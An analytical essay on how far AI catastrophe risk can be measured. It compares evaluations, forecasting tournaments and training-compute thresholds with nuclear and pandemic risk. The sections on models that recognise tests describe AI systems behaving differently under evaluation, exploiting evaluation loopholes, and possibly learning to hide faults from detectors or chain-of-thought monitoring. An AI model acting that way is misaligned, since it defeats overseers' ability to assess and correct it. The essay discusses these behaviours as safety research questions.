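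Their argument also implies that AI risk is easier to measure in principle than nuclear risk. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers thought in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more observations resolved the question. The chance of nuclear war in the next ten years, by contrast, depends on events that haven't happened yet, so no amount of observation now would remove much of the uncertainty. The asteroid comparison is fair as long as AI systems, like asteroids, don't respond to the people studying them.

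### Models that recognise tests

There is now evidence that models respond to being tested, at least some of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before a model's release.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an analysis that searched a model's internal workings for signs that it recognised a test. These signs appeared in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, and in 16% of an evaluation of destructive behaviour in coding, but in under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

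These recognition rates don't show that the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. Behaviour can also vary for reasons unrelated to testing. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that a measure of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) shifted by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was phrased as a question. Unplanned differences like this can also make a test unrepresentative, but researchers can find and correct them by varying the wording.

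More realistic tests can also make it harder for models to recognize that they are being tested. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute asked models whether samples of work came from an evaluation or real use. On ordinary tasks, their accuracy was close to chance. When the evaluation gave models a chance to sabotage safety research, the two models in that comparison could tell it from real use when asked. So the institute had imitated routine work convincingly, but not yet the rare situation that its test was about. Both models are now well behind the frontier, and the newer one was slightly better at telling the difference.

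Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new models would do serious harm if they got the chance, and that a test never fails a safe model. If the test catches 80% of the harmful models, the chance that a passing model is harmful falls to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%. If it catches only 10%, the chance is still about 9%. The developer sees the same passing result in both cases. It needs the test's catch rate to tell which figure applies, but the records don't show the harmful models that the test missed.

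Researchers can estimate a catch rate by planting flaws, as in the auditing experiments described earlier, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble natural ones. A fall in the number of visible faults is therefore ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would also have detected something worse. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Treating fewer warning signs as bad news seems rare in other fields, although generals may also worry when a hostile army suddenly goes quiet.

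### Volkswagen and the Soviet Union

Other fields have also had to measure things that behave differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel engines to turn on their full emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, according to a passage that Karnofsky quotes, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. The laboratory test was precise and repeatable, but it didn't show how much these cars polluted in normal driving.

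Karnofsky guessed that regulators caught Volkswagen because independent testers could measure emissions on the road, and because engineers could understand the software that produced the false readings. Road tests by researchers at West Virginia University did expose the discrepancy. Karnofsky doubted that either check would work for AI, because testers shouldn't give an AI system a real opportunity to overpower people, and because AI systems may be too opaque for anyone to find the equivalent of Volkswagen's code. The first doubt applies only to the worst outcomes. Developers can watch for lesser misconduct in real use, and METR credits OpenAI's monitoring of how its models are used internally with revealing relevant incidents.

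The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded a secret programme to make them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Throughout this period, a count of declared weapons laboratories would have been falsely reassuring. Nuclear specialists also face intelligent opponents, which is one reason the National Academies doubted that a single figure for nuclear risk would be useful.

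Other fields also face adversaries who conceal things and adapt to measurement. AI differs partly in how the concealment can arise. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their deceptive software deliberately, and Soviet officials knew they were lying. If Wentworth is right, a developer trying to remove a model's faults could instead train it to hide them, and nobody would know. He notes that selection pressure also leads large organisations to hide problems without anyone consciously intending it. But a developer can apply far more pressure to a model, far faster, than a manager can apply to a department.

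The other new element is that the inspected party might become much more capable than its inspectors, whereas Soviet scientists were no cleverer than Western ones. Karnofsky borrows a comparison from Ajeya Cotra in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials the child designs. Some candidates want to help, some want to please, and some want the money. The child could run many more interviews without getting much better at telling them apart. No other field discussed here has this problem, and AI has it only if systems become far more capable than people, even people helped by other AI systems.

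AI developers also have advantages that Western governments lacked when studying Soviet officials. They can copy a model, put it in the same situation thousands of times with small changes, and record every calculation it makes.

### Could looking inside provide a second check?

Interpretability, the study of those internal calculations, is the most promising source of evidence that doesn't depend on a model's behavior. Karnofsky thought it might eventually let researchers detect deception directly. A system might make its own internals misleading, but he expected this to be quite a bit harder than behaving deceptively. The measurements of test recognition are a modest example of what researchers can already do, because they came from a model's internal activity and did not rely on what the model said.

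The value of a second check depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose a test of behaviour and a test of a model's internals each miss 20% of harmful models. If the misses are independent, only 4% get past both, but if both tests miss the same models, 20% still get through and the second test only makes people more confident that the models are safe. Reactor engineers have the same problem when a flood disables both the outside power and the backup generators.

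Developers could easily create a common cause of this kind by accident. If they train a model until the internal detector stops finding deception, they may get a model that doesn't deceive, or one whose deception the detector can't find. METR praised OpenAI for not training against its model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), because such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. Developers presumably need to avoid training against an internal detector for the same reason.

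Researchers would also have to calibrate the detector on planted deceptions in each new generation of models. If it kept working through large changes in ability and design without retuning, that would be much better evidence about the next model than a record of good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a mind is liable to change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent, so any conclusion about that step would still depend on an untested theory of how minds change. They are right that no experiment on weaker systems could remove that dependence. Astronomers also relied on untested extrapolation when they sent the first probes to the outer planets, but their theory of gravity had already predicted eclipses and the return of comets. Interpretability researchers do not yet have a theory with anything like that record.

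## Do experts disagree more about AI than about other catastrophes?

People who want a probability for an AI catastrophe have to ask experts. The National Academies found that analysts of nuclear war often do the same. If AI risk were uniquely hard to measure, AI experts should disagree more than experts on other catastrophes do, and evidence should reduce their disagreement less.

When well-informed people argue over the same evidence for months and stay far apart, the evidence probably doesn't settle the question. But neither agreement nor disagreement is conclusive. Experts who have read the same papers can agree and still be wrong, and experts can disagree about something easy to measure if they define it differently.

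### One tournament, three catastrophes

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams that discussed the questions and wrote up the main arguments for high and low forecasts.

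The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate forecasters, so it paid participants for persuasive arguments and for predicting what others would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, people who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to make better short-range forecasts. Nobody knows whether they also make better forecasts about 2100, so the score is an untested proxy for long-range accuracy.

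The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. The AI figures come from Hadshar, the nuclear ones from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and those for engineered pathogens from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

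| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Engineered-pathogen catastrophe | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Engineered-pathogen extinction | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |

The ratio between the two groups' forecasts of catastrophe is largest for AI, but for extinction, AI's ratio is about the same as that for nuclear weapons and much smaller than that for engineered pathogens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that the two groups were furthest apart on AI, which is true in percentage points. The gap for catastrophe is nearly 10 points for AI, 4 for nuclear weapons and about 2 for engineered pathogens. But a gap in percentage points tends to be largest for whichever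 risk people think is most likely. For example, the two forecasts of extinction from an engineered pathogen are less than one point apart, even though one is a hundred times the other.

That hundredfold gap is uncertain because only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. The institute had also kept the question out of the main tournament, for fear that discussion would produce dangerous ideas, so nobody had to give reasons. In the same survey, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from natural pathogens at 0.85% and the superforecasters put it at 1%, so the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. Both groups could draw on a long history of natural epidemics, whereas engineered pandemics have no history. This suggests that disagreement is greater where there is no historical record, including outside AI.

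AI does stand out over shorter periods. For 2030, the experts' median for an AI catastrophe was 0.35% and the superforecasters' was 0.01%, a ratio of 35, compared with 2 for nuclear weapons. Probabilities this small are hard to interpret, though. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction (such as one in a million) instead of a percentage, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower. One of its employees guessed that the wording affected tournament participants less because they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities.

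The experts may also have been an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and their movement has long worried about AI. A commenter on the announcement noted that about half of the experts dropped out, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

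### Nuclear experts disagree too

The nuclear ratio of 2 for catastrophe may not be typical either. A later and larger survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The medians were 5% and 1%, a ratio of 5, which is close to the tournament's 5.6 for AI.

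The two sets of nuclear forecasts are also hard to reconcile. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, or around 800 million people, by 2050. Two years later, a different sample gave only a 1% chance of 10 million deaths, a much lower threshold, by 2045. The five-year difference in deadlines can't explain the gap. But the tournament took place in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when nuclear war may have seemed more likely.

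Tournament participants who disagreed about nuclear risk argued over familiar questions, namely whether the bombings of 1945 should count towards a base rate, how dangerous the near misses had been, and whether smoke from burning cities would cause a nuclear winter. One team reported that the choice of base rate could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. The institute suspects that nuclear winter explains why the groups were much further apart on extinction than on catastrophe. Even so, it found less disagreement overall about nuclear weapons than about AI.

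Estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism vary far more than those for AI. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) found published estimates of the annual chance of an attack that ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two, so the highest is over a billion times the lowest.

Multiplying probabilities can easily produce a range like that. Suppose a terrorist group has to overcome 20 obstacles, such as stealing the uranium and building a bomb that works. If it has a one-in-two chance at each, its chance of overcoming them all is about one in a million. If it has a one-in-three chance at each, its overall chance is about one in 3.5 billion. Few people could defend one in two over one in three for any single obstacle.

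Downes and Hobbs conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", for which any number is misleading, and that analysts should use their models to find out where they disagree. The range they found is between the most extreme estimates, so it is fairer to compare it with the extremes for AI than with the ratio between two medians. Hadshar lists published estimates of the probability of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI over roughly the next century, which run from 0.0005% to 10%, a factor of 20,000. Including an estimate near 100% would raise this factor to about 200,000, which is still thousands of times smaller than the range for nuclear terrorism.

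### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters in the tournament changed the other group's views much in four months, despite rewards for good arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought because the right answers would not be known any time soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

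Disagreement also persisted on risks other than AI, so its persistence on AI doesn't show that AI is uniquely unmeasurable. The groups moved apart on engineered pathogens, where the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk fell by an order of magnitude during the tournament while the experts' rose slightly. Some of that change may reflect dropout, since the number of biorisk experts answering fell from 14 to seven.

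Participants were also mostly exchanging arguments, and new events might have had more effect. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compared forecasts with outcomes on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. For instance, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the average probability given to the actual outcome was 24.6% among experts and 9.7% among superforecasters.

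The experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, so this result favors the worried side less than it appears to. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also underestimated the cost of green hydrogen by more than superforecasters did. One explanation is that experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for carbon capture.

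The groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their forecasts of risk by 2100 were also all close to zero. The questions resolved so far are therefore almost no help in deciding whom to believe about extinction, although more will resolve in 2030.

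### The search for a deciding event

The tournament asked about 45 shorter-run indicators, and the participants most and least concerned about AI gave surprisingly similar answers. Because the two groups expect much the same over the next few years, the outcomes of those years will give little evidence about which group is right about the rest of the century.

In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 21 AI experts and three superforecasters came up with 75 questions whose answers would make them significantly revise their views of AI risk. The researchers scored each question by its "value of information", which is roughly how far someone expects the answer to shift their forecast.

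Suppose you put the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of some warning sign by 2030 at 20%. If seeing the sign would raise your forecast to 18%, not seeing it must lower your forecast to 8%, because 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 8 = 10. Your expected shift is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.2 percentage points. A dramatic sign that you consider very unlikely has little value by this measure, since you will probably learn only that it didn't happen.

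In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024, the institute brought together 11 worried experts and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. They looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their forecasts closer. One candidate was whether evaluators such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

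The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI in that period, including outcomes less bad than extinction, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. The tournament showed a similar pattern. Among those who answered its closing survey, experts' forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 were about nine times the superforecasters'. When the institute asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labour) would arrive by 2070, the ratio fell to 6 for extinction by 2100 and to a little over 2 for extinction by 2200. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how quickly AI would cause harm, which events could eventually settle.

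Nuclear experts name events that would change their forecasts, but mostly very large ones. Participants in Williams and colleagues' survey said that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe, and experts thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. Smaller developments, such as a North Korean nuclear test, left the median forecast unchanged. The median also stayed the same if submarines became easier to find, even though the theory of first-strike stability implies that this should matter a lot. The median expert thought that six policies would together halve the risk, but it would take centuries of peace to check this.

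AI test results would change some experts' risk estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had reached several new levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That is a bigger change than the fighting between Russia and NATO would produce, and an evaluation can show whether models have reached those levels. However, the experts might not change their estimates as much as they predicted.

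### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that biology poses much existential risk, objects to how people choose what to worry about when the evidence is this thin. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, he praised effective altruists' work on poverty and health but said they had turned to causes with less evidence behind them. He calls one such pattern "regression to the inscrutable", in which scrutiny makes one risk look smaller and attention moves to another that is harder to scrutinise. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, he says he has struggled to get effective altruists to tell him directly what the biological threat is supposed to be.

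Some well-known estimates fit his description. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pathogens and 0.1% from nuclear war. Ord's estimates are highest for the risks where there is the least evidence to contradict him. His figure for nuclear war is close to that of the tournament's superforecasters, but his figures for AI and engineered pathogens are 26 and 330 times theirs, respectively. His definition is broader than theirs, since it includes permanent damage to humanity's prospects as well as extinction.

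The same pattern would appear if Ord were right. Humans have survived natural diseases for hundreds of thousands of years, which rules out a high rate of extinction from them, but we have no such record to limit our estimates of the danger from a technology that nobody has built yet. A risk that is hard to measure could be small or large, so Thorstad can fairly ask for an argument that this one is large.

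*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, argues that sceptics also need a story about the future, and describes four in which humanity might survive. Scientists may never manage to build extremely powerful AI, or the world may ban it. If someone does build it, its goals may be harmless, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. The paper argues that these stories can be as speculative as stories of doom, and that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence in them.

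Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 75% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.25 to the fourth power, or about 0.4%. If each has a 58% chance, it is about 3%. These results are close to the superforecasters' and experts' medians for AI extinction by 2100, although Cappelen and colleagues consider a much longer period. A moderate disagreement about each step can therefore produce an eightfold gap. To get the risk down to one in a million, a sceptic would need about 97% confidence in every step.

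People sometimes have a good reason to avoid scrutiny. Biosecurity specialists who described exactly how an engineered pathogen could kill billions might help someone make one. The Forecasting Research Institute kept the question out of its main tournament because of the same concern. Thorstad may therefore be unable to get the details he wants even if the threat is real, but without those details outsiders can't tell a real threat from an exaggerated one.

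The superforecasters' choices also suggest that attention to AI isn't only a habit of effective altruists. When the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI one. They possibly considered AI work underfunded. When the closing survey asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, they put nuclear weapons first.

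## Does training compute track AI risk?

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an AI input that outsiders can count in physical units. Lawmakers in Europe and California already use it to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Climate scientists can convert emissions into warming with a single formula, and training compute would be similarly useful if it could be converted into AI risk.

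### Counting operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates the hardware and money needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The run would therefore take about 10,000 of these chips a year, even at top speed. On optimistic assumptions, renting enough newer chips would cost about $70 million.

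Developers plan expensive training runs carefully, and can estimate the compute from the model's design and the amount of data before training starts. An evaluation has to wait until there is a model to test. Companies that rent out chips can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. Using less compute to stay under a limit also produces a worse model, at least if the training method stays the same.

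Compute has correlated with capability too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, here on a different scale. For models trained in the same way, they fit the line

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k shows how much extra compute helps and b reflects the quality of the training method. Their average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so a tenfold increase covers a bit more than a third of the distance between them.

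### The legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover.

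A provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting a systemic risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) lists the Commission's criteria, which include benchmark results, autonomy and the number of business users.

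California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. That total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law takes effect in January 2026, and a developer counts as large only if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Large developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year, report assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and protect whistleblowers, according to ZwillGen, another law firm. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used a threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

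Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to an Austrian regulator's estimate in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26. Danger doesn't suddenly begin at either threshold, because most risks vary continuously, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out.

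### How quickly the thresholds go out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26 ÷ g² in two years. With g = 3, that is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold. With g = 6, it is about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds.

Estimates of g vary widely. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and others found about 3 for 2012–2023, looking only at pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held data and model size fixed and found a lower figure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derived a rate from METR's time horizons, but used only two families of models to estimate how much compute helps. The highest figures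 are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which looked at how much less compute later models needed to match an existing level of capability.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | What needs 10^26 FLOP now would need in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 3.9 × 10^25 |
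| The 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | METR's time horizon | 3.5× | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | Index of 38 benchmarks | 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 3.9 × 10^23 to 2.8 × 10^22 |

Even the individual estimates are uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for only three generations of Meta's Llama models. The first two imply gains of about 5× and 4× a year, but the third implies 20×, and they don't know why. Their full range is 1× (no progress) to 50×.

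Regulators should probably care most about catch-up algorithmic progress, because it determines how soon someone could train a model below the compute threshold that is as dangerous as one now above it. But the evidence on it is thin. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* pointed out that the analysis leaves out closed models without good compute estimates, although the reply was that including them would probably raise the estimated rate of progress.

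The efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. The 2024 study implies that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested key innovations on small models and surveyed others, but could account for less than a hundredfold gain at that scale. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, attributes most of the total to the transformer, a new model architecture, and to a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more as compute grows. If this is right, the same discovery improves efficiency far more for a frontier developer than for a hobbyist.

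This matters because *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulating AI through compute would become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An A100 running at top speed for a year performs about 10^22 FLOP. Reducing a training run from 10^26 FLOP to that level would take a little over eight years if the compute required fell by a factor of 3 each year, about five years at a factor of 6, and a little over two at a factor of 60. Gundlach and colleagues' results give reason to doubt the shorter times, since the savings may be smaller for smaller training runs.

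### Better models from less training

With GPT-5, capability rose without a matching rise in training compute, and no one was trying to evade a threshold. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If OpenAI had continued its earlier trend, pre-training GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Yet Ho and colleagues' capability score for GPT-5 is 0.56 units higher than for GPT-4.5, about a year's progress at the frontier.

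Epoch attributes this to OpenAI putting more effort into post-training, the later stage that refines what a model has learned. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods cut the pre-training needed for the same performance by a factor of ten. In Epoch's example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Epoch thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale because that would have taken too much time, data and experimentation.

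Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. That advice is outdated. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute for reasoning tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, although Epoch didn't expect the pace to last much beyond a year. California's decision to count later stages looks better now. It is still unclear what else to count, such as whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training data.

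Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders cannot easily check this because developers do not publish exact figures for closed models. A regulator can ask the developer, but researchers studying the trend mostly have to rely on open models and public estimates.

Neither legal threshold counts the compute used to run a model after training, though using more of it can also make the model more dangerous. Suppose a model finds a working way to break into a computer 5% of the time. Someone who runs it 50 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50) if the attempts are independent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this kind of repeated sampling among the ways to change a model's risk without more training.

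Running models is also becoming more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines one estimate of this trend with three for training and arrives at an efficiency gain of about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. The paper examines whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all the other inputs combined.

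### A first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but these relationships are all imprecise. Some abilities appear to improve suddenly while errors fall smoothly, and models have got worse at a few tasks as they grew.

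Defenders of compute thresholds see them as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They argue that regulators need something they can measure early, and that a crude measure is good enough if crossing the threshold mainly leads to reporting and tests. The test results can then determine which safeguards the model needs. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a limit before carrying out a full risk assessment. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money.

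The opposite mistake, missing a dangerous model below the threshold, is worse because the model may never face a mandatory test, so regulators may not find out that the filter missed it. The EU's power to designate such models helps only if someone notices them. According to SB 53's own findings, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, because open models that run on personal computers are close behind.

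The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail. A more basic criticism is that compute measures neither danger nor safeguards. Two copies of a model would have the same training compute even if one refused to help with weapons and sat on a secure server, while the other had its safeguards removed and could be downloaded by anyone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise considers capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk and compute a more distant one.

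This criticism rules out compute as a measure of risk, but compute can still serve as a filter if regulators keep the threshold up to date. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect changes such as better algorithms. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The threshold in the law's text was still unchanged in late July.

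People disagree about whether the compute threshold should be raised or lowered. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies. *The Closing Window* argues that regulators must lower the threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute. A single threshold can't both pick out the most advanced models and catch every model above a fixed level of danger, because the first purpose requires raising it as the frontier advances and the second requires lowering it as training gets more efficient.

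### Why compute can't keep score

Using compute to decide which models to test is very different from using it to judge whether AI safety is making progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capabilities rise by 0.55 units a year, and that they would still rise by about 0.3 if training compute stayed constant. In that case, someone who watched only compute would see no change while capabilities grew at more than half their usual rate. They would also have mistaken GPT-5 for a step towards safety, because it was probably trained with less compute than its predecessor.

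Rising compute doesn't show that safety work has failed, either. Most of this work tries to change what models do with their abilities, or what people can do with the models, and the number of training operations is the same whether it succeeds or not. Campaigners who want governments to limit training runs have a direct reason to track compute. But if compute stays under a legal limit, that is evidence that developers are complying, and it doesn't show how much the risk has fallen.

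### Training compute on the four tests

Researchers can check the link between compute and capability on many ordinary models, so compute passes part of the first test. Smaller harms are much less useful for checking the link to catastrophe, because they also depend on how many people use a model and what safeguards it has.

Researchers have repeatedly measured how prediction errors fall as training compute grows, although this past pattern may not continue. But they have no tested causal model of how a more capable system leads to a catastrophe.

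Stability is training compute's greatest weakness as a measure of AI risk. The capability that developers get from a given amount of compute may change severalfold in a year, and researchers disagree about the size of the change. By comparison, the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide has stayed roughly constant since 1850.

Compute has an advantage over evaluations on the fourth test, because a model may change its answers when it recognises an evaluation but has no control over how many operations went into training it. Developers can still react to a threshold, such as by stopping just below it or by training a small model on a large one's outputs. Epoch attributes OpenAI's choices for GPT-5 to competition and better returns from post-training, so a regulator who watched only for evasion would have missed the change.

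## What do capability thresholds and safety scores show about the chance of catastrophe?

Training compute gives only a rough idea of what a model can do, so developers also test their models for specific dangerous abilities. The leading developers publish safety frameworks, policies that set out in advance which abilities would worry them and how they would respond. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and many have published frameworks since. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a typical framework describes how a catastrophe might happen, which safeguards are adequate at each level of ability, and how the company will make sure it follows its own rules.

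### How a developer makes a finding

The developer first defines a dangerous ability. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It reaches "Critical" if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Testers then look for the ability using question sets, simulated networks and experts who try to get dangerous help from the model. The developer uses the results to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer can't tell, it may treat the model as if it had.

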